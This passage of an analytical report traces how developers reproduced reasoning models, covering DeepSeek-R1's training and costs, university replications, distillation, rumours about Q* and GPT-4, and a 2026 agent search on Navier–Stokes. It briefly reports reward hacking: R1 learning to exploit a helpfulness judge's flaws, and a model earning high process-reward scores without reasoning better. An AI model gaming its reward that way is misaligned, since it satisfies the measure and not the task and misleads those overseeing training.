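The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, worth 3.3 points each, so the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the December o1 is about a fifth of one problem. The problems had also been public for most of a year. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent.

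DeepSeek (2024) said that R1-Lite matched o1-preview on mathematics. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that, by DeepSeek's own account, R1-Lite beat o1-preview and four other models on three of six tests. The speed surprised outsiders. A forum user who posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* the same day wrote that they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

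R1's lag depends on the starting point, as Gopher's did. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI published o1's first results, but only 34 days after the version of o1 that it matched. Neither figure includes the time between OpenAI's first private success and its announcement, which only OpenAI knows.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it posted with the model and later revised. It started from V3-Base, the pretrained model behind the V3 chatbot, and used reinforcement learning alone to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. At each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers to math problems and ran code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the proper markers, but the reward did not depend on how it reached the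 answer.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If *r* is an answer's reward, its score is

(*r* − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for the markers. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. A base model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this method can help it do so reliably.

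Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew longer without any instruction to make them longer. They also contained more self-corrections. The word "wait" hardly occurred early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek hadn't given the model examples of self-correction at this stage, although the model's pretraining text had contained plenty of worked solutions.

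R1-Zero was awkward to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

1. It selected several thousand correct and readable solutions by R1-Zero, rewrote them in a more natural style with the help of V3 and human annotators, and trained V3-Base on them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
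3. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

In the last round of training, DeepSeek used a separate model to judge helpfulness, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer use, R1 learned to exploit the judge's flaws instead of giving better answers.

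These stages added only two points to the AIME score. They improved programming and the handling of ordinary requests far more. On the site Codeforces, the model rose from the 80th to the 96th percentile of human competitors. The discovery that mattered for mathematics had therefore already come with R1-Zero, and most of the remaining work was product development.

### What failed, and what it cost

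Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes several failures.

DeepSeek's first experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve their AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek got substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

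It also tried a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Steps were hard to define and harder to check for correctness. The model in training also learned to earn high scores without reasoning better, and retraining the scorer to prevent this took more compute.

DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo. A language model can continue a sentence in far more ways than a Go player can continue a game, so DeepSeek had to limit the search, which could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a model to judge unfinished solutions, and DeepSeek found this model hard to train. DeepSeek wrote that these failures don't prove that either approach is hopeless.

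DeepSeek, a well-informed follower, had these three approaches among its candidates and had to test them even though OpenAI had named the general method. The supplement places them only in "the early stages" of the project, so we can't tell which failures came before o1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) observes that papers rarely record the order of a project's intermediate steps.

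The supplement also lists the cost of the successful runs. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of chip time, producing the training examples took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost about $6 million, so the reasoning training accounted for less than 5 per cent of the combined cost.

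Newspapers emphasized the $294,000 figure, but it leaves out almost everything that counts as search cost. It excludes the failed runs with small models, the process reward models, the tree search, salaries and the human annotators' pay. The supplement also mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips but doesn't give their cost. OpenAI has published no costs for o1, so, as with GPT-3 and its replicas, nobody outside the two companies can say how much trial and error the follower avoided.

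DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 198 hours and R1 for about 80, less than 12 days in total. It spent the other 118 days or so between the releases of o1-preview and R1 on experiments, data and software, and on waiting for V3-Base.

### The same search at a university

A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began trying to reproduce o1 on the day of its release and published its progress as it went. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not expect to match o1 but wanted to reduce the total amount of trial and error worldwide by reporting their failures as well as their successes.

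The group began with OpenAI's eight published samples of reasoning. They counted the words and found that harder problems came with longer reasoning, and that "wait" and "alternatively" tended to mark a change of direction. Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped how o1 had worked through an equation. The group concluded from this that it needed training examples with wrong turns and corrections.

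Qin and colleagues tried four ways to produce such examples. They ran a tree search guided by a process reward model, then turned it into continuous text with the dead ends left in. They also let a model choose when to go back, had one model criticise another's reasoning, and had people write down their whole thought process. By 8 October, training on 327 examples with mistakes and corrections had produced a score about 8 points higher on a standard set of mathematical problems than training on direct solutions. They believed this was the most important component of o1 they had decoded, but conceded that they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how o1 worked.

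Six weeks later the group reported a much easier method. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of solutions they had obtained from o1 by careful prompting. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview under similar limits. OpenAI's small model o1-mini solved 21, so the distilled model was still well short of OpenAI's best.

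Huang and colleagues also asserted that many teams were distilling o1 without admitting it. As evidence, they ranked seven replication attempts by openness, giving R1-Lite 20 points out of 100 and their own two reports 76 and 79. The ranking shows that most teams disclosed little, but a secretive team may have been hiding a good method of its own rather than distillation.

Tree search remained popular until R1 appeared. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 plan for reproducing o1, makes search central to both training and use, and warns that distillation can't make a model better than its teacher.

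The university group in Shanghai and DeepSeek both had the same announcement, graphs and eight samples, and both considered tree search and process reward models. After ten weeks, DeepSeek had R1-Lite, while the Shanghai group had a distilled model and a good account of what it had tried. Since both had this information, something else must explain the difference. DeepSeek had far more chips, its own training software and several large base models, and it may have had a head start.

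### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's behaviour. They collected 59,000 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking, Google's reasoning model, solve them. They then picked 1,000 questions that were hard, varied and clean, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Gemini's reasoning for those questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, not counting the work of collecting the solutions.

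The Qwen model's AIME score rose from 26.7 per cent before this training to 50 per cent afterwards. Then, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the team replaced the stop marker with the word "Wait", which sometimes led the model to find a mistake. This raised the score to 56.7 per cent, a gain of two problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) questions this technique, pointing out that any model will seem to improve with more reasoning time if researchers first cut its reasoning short, whether or not it has learned from a reasoning model.

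More than half of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from the 1,000 examples, and barely more than half of those had the right answer. So few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. They presumably trained it to reason longer and more carefully with what it had already learned, which would explain why training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

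OpenAI had hidden its model's reasoning partly to protect its lead. Three months later, Google made its own model's reasoning available, and that was good enough for a follower trying to surpass o1-preview. Keeping outputs secret protects a leader only until another developer shares the outputs of a comparable model.

### Would DeepSeek have got there anyway?

DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics when OpenAI announced o1. Seven months earlier, in February 2024, it had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Several groups had also tried versions of rewarding a model for correct answers since 2022.

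But GRPO is only part of the method. The Nature supplement lists the February paper among studies of step-by-step rewards, which R1 did not use. DeepSeek had the algorithm for seven months before o1-preview without announcing anything like R1, then announced R1-Lite ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek could have discovered the rest independently, but the timing would be quite a coincidence.

DeepSeek's supplement describes experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". About 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the small model's AIME score to 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version. If DeepSeek did this before o1's launch on 12 September, it had found the essential method on its own.

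The sentence can also mean that the model, not the experiment, was older than o1. The stated purpose was to use a base model that couldn't have seen any o1-style reasoning, which depends only on the model's age. Two details favour this reading. DeepSeek also tested the result on the 2025 AIME, so at least part of the work took place in 2025. Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek says that its early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model failed, which would be odd if a model of that size had already succeeded in August.

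One of the larger models with which reinforcement learning finally worked had 32 billion parameters and appears to be Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba released on 19 September 2024, a week after o1-preview. If so, DeepSeek was still testing whether the method worked at larger sizes after it had heard about o1. In the 20-approach example, a developer that doubts a solution exists gives up when its favourite approach fails, while a follower that knows one exists keeps trying. Small models had failed, and o1 was a good reason to pay for training a bigger one, though DeepSeek hasn't said whether that was its reasoning.

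Distillation is the remaining explanation. In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had been trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI models, but says it didn't collect them on purpose. If the pretraining data ended in July 2024, before o1's release, as the supplement states, V3-Base can't have learned o1's style of reasoning from those pages.

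Outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, because DeepSeek hasn't released its data. In April 2025 *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) said the sources of the problems used to train R1-Zero were unknown. The supplement to DeepSeek's own paper later gave the number and type of problems, but not the problems themselves. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of that paper's referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure. But other laboratories had since obtained very good results with reinforcement learning alone, so DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's outputs. That is the best argument against distillation as the main explanation, although it shows only that DeepSeek could have managed without it.

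Most likely, DeepSeek had most of the parts by the summer of 2024 and learned from o1 which of them to combine and how far to push them. Moonshot AI's paper on Kimi k1.5, released the same day as R1, also describes reinforcement learning without tree search or process reward models. The two teams may have settled on the same simple method because they followed the same hint, or because the problem has only one practical solution. Either way, a delay of several months without o1 is plausible, and nothing DeepSeek has published contradicts it, but a delay of several years is hard to believe.

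### What R1 passed on

DeepSeek released the trained R1 and R1-Zero models with the paper and let anyone train on their outputs. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's 800,000 examples. Several teams worked with models of about 32 billion parameters, so we can compare how much different kinds of help improved scores on the 2024 AIME.

| What the 32-billion-parameter model learned from | AIME 2024 (%) |
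|---|---|
| No reasoning training (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 26.7 |
| 17,000 examples from QwQ (Sky-T1) | 43.3 |
| Its own trial and error, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini (s1, without the "Wait" trick) | 50.0 |
| 17,000 examples from R1 (Bespoke-32B) | 63.3 |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 |

DeepSeek ran the trial-and-error experiment itself, to find out whether a small model could do without a teacher. A developer that knew the whole method and had the compute to apply it could raise the model's score by about 20 points, while training on R1's outputs raised it by 46. The ChatGPT imitations of 2023 had copied a style and learned few new abilities, but here training on a leader's outputs worked much better than repeating the leader's method on a model of the same size. The teacher's quality also mattered, since the two sets of 17,000 examples led to scores 20 points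 apart.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Muennighoff's team soon replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's in s1.1, an improved version of their model. Larger developers instead adopted R1's method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes another computer scientist, Subbarao Kambhampati, as saying DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

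### Lambert's argument

The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that new technical recipes don't normally protect a company from competition, because "the motivation of a proof of concept or leaks normally get the knowledge out". R1's price supported the point about competition, since DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of its output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's.

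Lambert's version of the claim is more careful than Wiener's, because Lambert says that a demonstration gives others a motive to search, not that it completes half of the work. This version also fits the autumn of 2024, when at least six teams announced attempts within about ten weeks.

Most of the field didn't learn the recipe from the proof of concept. Lambert recalls in his post that until R1, researchers were "staring at potentially misleading blog posts", and he says R1 ended the uncertainty. After four months of strong motivation, researchers had plans centred on tree search and a good deal of distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that, despite many attempts, nobody had openly reproduced o1's steady improvement with longer reasoning. A few companies with strong base models and plenty of chips did work out a method. Everybody else learned it because DeepSeek, one of those companies,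 chose to publish when it could have kept quiet, as OpenAI had.

A defender of Lambert could answer that once several companies had a recipe, one of them was bound to publish it eventually. That is plausible for 2025, when Chinese developers were competing to release the best free model. It would be less plausible if every company that succeeded had OpenAI's reasons for secrecy.

A lab can benefit from a recipe before others learn it. OpenAI had announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 appeared. It was not yet generally available, but Lambert thought it probably kept OpenAI ahead.

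## Leaks and rumours about AI systems that pointed the wrong way

In November 2023, ten months before OpenAI announced o1, the press reported that the company had made a breakthrough with a secret project called Q*. The project seems to have been real, but many outsiders guessed wrong about its method. Such a rumour gives a follower weak evidence that a capability is achievable and often an unreliable hint about how to achieve it.

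### What an unreliable hint is worth

The doubtful developer in the 20-approach example gave a solution a 20 per cent chance and did not search. Suppose it now hears a rumour that a rival has succeeded, and such a rumour is three times as likely to circulate if a solution exists as if none does. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a 43 per cent chance. The search is profitable on average above about 40 per cent, so the developer should start, spending an average of $80 million for an expected return of $86 million. If the rumour were only twice as likely when a solution exists, the chance would rise to 33 per cent and the developer should still not search.

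If two newspapers print the same story from the same source, a developer that counts them as separate evidence will estimate the probability at 69 per cent instead of 43.

Suppose a follower knows that a solution exists and hears a hint naming five of the 20 approaches. It tests those five first. If the hint is right, it needs three tries on average. If the hint is wrong, it uses five tries on those approaches and then needs eight more on average to search the other 15, for a total of 13. With no hint, it would need 10.5 on average. The hint therefore helps if it is right more than 25 per cent of the time, which only requires it to be better than picking five approaches at random.

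A follower that has only a rumour is in a worse position, because the failure of the five hinted approaches also makes it doubt the rumour. If it was initially 43 per cent confident that the capability was achievable and thought the hint as likely to be wrong as right, its confidence falls to 27 per cent after the five failures. Searching the other 15 approaches would then cost $65 million on average for an expected return of $55 million, so it gives up and misses the solution if it was among them.

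### Q*

The fullest early report was Reuters's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), which cited two people familiar with the matter. They said that several researchers had sent the board a letter before it dismissed Sam Altman, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said that Q* could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about its future. The reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

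Parts of the story soon came into doubt. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. Reuters first reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the project in an internal message. A later version says that Mira Murati had told employees what the media were about to report, and it cites OpenAI's statement that she did not comment on the accuracy of the reporting. But when The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak", which The Decoder reasonably took as indirect confirmation that the project existed.

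The reports revealed almost nothing about the method, so people guessed at it from its name, Q\*. Q is a standard symbol in reinforcement learning for the expected reward from an action, and A\* is a well-known search algorithm. Two days after the Reuters story, Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, guessed that OpenAI had a language model search a tree of reasoning steps, scored each step with a process reward model, and trained the language model on the scores. He remarked that nobody had ever speculated so much from only a method's name.

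It was a sensible guess. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* describes an experiment from earlier that year in which rewarding each step worked significantly better than rewarding only the final answer. The resulting system solved 78 per cent of a sample of hard problems. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* listed other evidence. Researchers at Princeton and DeepMind had published a tree search for language models in May, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had said in October that real creativity required search. OpenAI had also recently hired Noam Brown, whose poker program planned ahead, from Meta. Meta's Yann LeCun guessed from this that Q* was an attempt at planning.

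If o1 is what Q* became, as outsiders generally assume, the reports were right that OpenAI had a promising method for mathematics. The guessers were right about reinforcement learning but probably wrong about tree search and step-by-step rewards. Lambert had changed his mind by December 2024, when he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that o1 could work without either. He drew on a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush, who had listed four "suspects" for the method: guessing and checking, rewarding steps, searching, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert now thought guessing, checking and learning to correct mistakes would be enough, although OpenAI might have used step rewards to produce some early training examples. OpenAI has not published enough to settle the question. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 soon matched o1 on mathematics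 without a tree search or step rewards, so followers did not need them, whatever OpenAI had done.

Several followers tried the wrong methods. Muennighoff and colleagues list tree search and systems of several cooperating models among the techniques that people had used to replicate o1, and DeepSeek also lost time on tree search and step rewards. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two in one training method, much as Lambert had imagined. The rumours plausibly encouraged some of this work, but a researcher in 2024 had good reasons to try tree search even without having heard of Q*. One reason was OpenAI's published experiment with step rewards, which was accurate but, like the rumours, turned out to be a poor guide to o1.

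A reply to Lambert's December post shows how the guesses influenced one reader. The reader wrote that OpenAI's announcement had originally suggested a single model writing a single line of reasoning, with no search, but that Lambert's earlier posts had persuaded them that a search was quite possible. A well-informed guess had made this reader less confident in the better answer.

### How big was GPT-4?

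The most popular rumour about GPT-4 began in August 2021, when Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras, spoke to Wired. He said that from talking to OpenAI he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. That would have made it about 570 times the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* is an apology by a blogger who helped to spread the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. The blogger had turned Feldman's remark into a headline that stated the figure as fact, and had shortened "several years" to "a few years". Altman denied the figure at an online meeting soon afterwards but asked people not to reveal what he had said, and the blogger did not publish a correction until April 2022. The correction had little effect. After ChatGPT came out that November, charts comparing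 GPT-3 with a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 went viral, and two of them drew a total of five million views. Techyes reports that Altman called one such chart "complete bullshit".

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and for the first time kept a model's size secret. The Decoder relayed a report by Semafor that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters. In July, Patel and Wong (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that it had more than a trillion and was a mixture of experts. Part of such a model consists of many sub-networks, only a few of which are used for each token, so it takes much less compute to run than its size suggests.

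Outsiders could partly check this report against the product. Patel and Wong calculated that even eight of Nvidia's newest chips could not run an ordinary trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. The argument only works if GPT-4 really had a trillion parameters, because a much smaller ordinary model would also have been fast and cheap.

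The published figures are also less independent than they look. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, lists 1.76 trillion parameters but cites Semafor's report of one trillion beside it. The same entry describes GPT-4 as 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which matches one trillion parameters rather than 1.76 trillion.

It's hard to find any research project that changed because of these numbers. Nobody could have acted on the rumour of 100 trillion parameters, because training a model of that size on as little text as GPT-3 would have cost about $7 billion at Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's price. GPT-4's training reportedly cost $100 million (Fortune, 2023). Even Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, has only 2.8 trillion parameters (Willison). The rumour may have discouraged some smaller developers from trying to match GPT-4, but that is a guess.

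A follower could use the report that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek-V3 and many other later models have that design. But Google had published work on very large models of this type before GPT-4, so the report at most made developers more confident in a known idea.

### Twenty billion parameters for ChatGPT

On 26 October 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a paper about a small program for writing code. One of its tables gave ChatGPT's size as 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so readers could easily assume that the researchers had accidentally revealed inside information. According to Xinzhiyuan, a Chinese technology outlet, screenshots of the table flooded the AI community.

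The paper was withdrawn from the preprint site four days later. In the withdrawal notice for *CodeFusion*, Singh, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) explain that they had no direct knowledge of ChatGPT's size and had relied solely on one article, which they had failed to cite. Forbes had published the article that February, before OpenAI released the version of the model that the table was supposed to describe. For a few days, a guess in a business magazine had been taken for a leak from Microsoft. The researchers still presented the work at a conference, and a Korean blogger, xdots (2023), noticed that the copy on Microsoft's site now listed ChatGPT's size as unknown.

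The withdrawal shows that the figure had no good source, but it could still be right. By DeepMind's scaling formula, a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's error if it was trained on enough text, so 20 billion was not absurd. A developer that believed the rumour would have had a reason to train a smaller model on more text, which was a good approach in 2023 regardless of how OpenAI had built ChatGPT.

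### A false result and a first-hand report

False reports can also spread through academic papers. In late 2024 an economics student at MIT posted a paper saying that scientists at a large company discovered many more new materials after they began to use an AI tool. The Atlantic, the Wall Street Journal and Nature's news section covered it, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu promoted it. Then someone with expertise in computational materials science noticed serious problems and told Acemoglu, who went to MIT. In May 2025 Acemoglu and MIT publicly withdrew their support. According to the forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, the academic literature had already cited the paper dozens of times. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had also used it in arguing that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

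The paper gave companies false evidence that a large gain was achievable. Its documented effect was on what people wrote and forecast. Some companies may have bought similar tools because of it, but the post doesn't describe any that did.

In the summer of 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders could not use the model, so they depended on second-hand information about as much as they had with Q*. This time, however, the three people who had built it described their approach in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They said they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, and had not used proof-checking programs. A follower could not confirm this, but named researchers describing their own work are a far better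 source than a project's name. In the 20-approach example, a hint that is right nine times out of ten cuts the search to four tries on average.

### When many teams follow the same hint

In the example, a wrong hint adds only 2.5 tries, which cost the follower $12.5 million. This assumes that there is only one follower and that it goes back to the other approaches afterwards.

Suppose instead that four followers know a solution exists and that each can make only five tries. If each picks its five approaches at random, each has a 25 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 68 per cent. If all four then follow the same hint, which is right half the time, each follower's chance doubles to 50 per cent. But they now succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 50 per cent. Each follower is right to use the hint, even though it makes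 the field less likely to find a solution.

The cost also grows if followers don't return to the approaches they dropped. They may have run out of money, or hired people who know only the fashionable approach. A follower that knows a solution exists but quits after the five hinted approaches fail loses the whole $200 million whenever the hint is wrong. For this follower, the hint has to be right 82 per cent of the time to be better than no hint.

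Teams in several places spent some months trying to reproduce o1 with tree search while a simpler method was available. By January 2025, Interconnects reported that attempts to replicate o1 were moving strongly away from explicit search. The detour probably delayed the field by months at most, because enough teams tried something else and those that failed with search could still change course. A university group with the budget for one serious attempt may have lost its only chance, but such groups seldom publish what they gave up.

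### Marketing, misdirection and mistakes

Altman helped keep the rumours going. The day before the board dismissed him in 2023, he told a summit that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently within the past couple of weeks. In August 2024, soon after Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, he posted a photograph of strawberries. He also replied "amazing tbh" to an anonymous joke account that was hinting at a breakthrough, which prompted a lot of speculation, according to DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024). OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 a month later (Metz, 2024). The teasing was good publicity for a real model, but followers could learn nothing from it about the method.

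Feldman also had something to gain, since his company sold hardware for training very large models. But he may have repeated in good faith what somebody at OpenAI had told him, and OpenAI's plans could have changed later. The Microsoft researchers seem simply to have been careless.

Lambert's word "psyop" suggests deliberate deception, and he wrote in a December post that OpenAI presented o1 in a way meant to make people think it used search. There is little evidence that OpenAI intended this. Its announcement named reinforcement learning as the method, and its researchers did the same in a public talk that October. The comparison with AlphaGo that misled some listeners came from an investment firm's introduction to an interview.

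The evidence is better that OpenAI considered how its disclosures would affect competitors. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed the board that a step the company was considering would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Musk v. Altman, and Willison quotes it. But OpenAI could discourage rivals in this way without telling them anything false.

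A leader that planted a false hint would take a risk. If the follower in the example realises that the hint is a lie, it can rule out the five approaches the hint pointed to and search the other 15, which takes eight tries on average. That is 2.5 fewer than if the leader had kept quiet.

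## The Navier–Stokes rumour of 2026 and searches run by AI agents

In September 2026 a rumour that was wrong in nearly every detail prompted OpenAI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in less than a week. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000.

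### A garbled rumour

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on Tuesday 1 September the company's researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour came from a different result, by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had proved blowup for the "forced" Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had worked for most of a year with AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that by 22 August they had a proof that the program Lean had checked.

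Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to find the source of the rumour. His posts appear in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of participants' writing. Glazer first heard, third-hand from an OpenAI employee, that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem, and then that it had solved two. None of the OpenAI people spreading the story could trace it to anyone outside the company, so their versions counted as one piece of evidence. He later learned that in the original version Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, "true". For Navier–Stokes, that would mean that flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what Buckmaster and Alpöge had found for the Euler equations.

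A mathematician learns slightly less from news of this kind than an engineer does. Whether smooth flows can blow up does not depend on anyone having proved it, so the mathematician learns only that a proof is within reach.

### The search

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August and considered it much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assigned teams of agents running on this model to every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

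The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that flows without an outside force stay smooth. Versions C and D state that a flow can blow up, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. A follower that trusted the original rumour would have worked only on A and B, but OpenAI's agents succeeded with C and D.

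OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved blowup for these equations in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. They decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They occasionally had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

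A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI must have started the first agents within about a day of hearing the rumour. If the Euler agents were among the first, the main problem was solved less than 40 hours after they finished. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine a cost estimate of several million dollars. OpenAI reported no solution to the Hodge conjecture, which the rumour had also covered.

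### The rumour and the new model

OpenAI says both the rumour and the new model's performance inspired the effort. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Altman wrote of the rumour about Anthropic, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

OpenAI would almost certainly have tried its new model on famous problems before long. On 1 September the model had been in training for only four days, and companies were already using such problems to show what their models could do. In May OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. On 1 August it announced ten more results, including one from an internal model. That month an internal Claude model settled an old question about the six-dimensional sphere, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

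Other people were also getting close. Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, though they had not finished checking it. Within three hours of their Euler announcement, a group at Caltech announced a blowup for the unforced Euler equations using a different method, although the mathematician Terence Tao noted that one part still lacked a rigorous proof. Tao saw no obstacle in principle to extending Buckmaster and Alpöge's method to Navier–Stokes. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for mathematical AI, argued that the same result was a few months away on consumer hardware.

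The rumour therefore probably brought the solution forward by weeks, or at most a few months. It may also have persuaded OpenAI to spend more at the start, but the agents' own success with Euler led to the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

When trials are cheap, a follower needs less assurance that a solution is achievable, but news of one can still direct its attention to a problem. In the 20-approach example, the doubtful developer would search without any news if each try cost less than about $2.2 million. OpenAI could spend several million dollars out of curiosity, so it did not have to be sure that a solution was within reach. The rumour gave it a reason to try these problems that week instead of thousands of others. In Bostrom's terms, the rumour was closer to an attention hazard than to an idea hazard.

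Agents also depend less than people do on news of others' success to keep working. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up when using it to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than 50 years old. Such an instruction can replace some of the confidence that a human team gets from a rival's success, although the people paying for the computation still have to be persuaded that the search is worthwhile.

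### The dispute over credit and data

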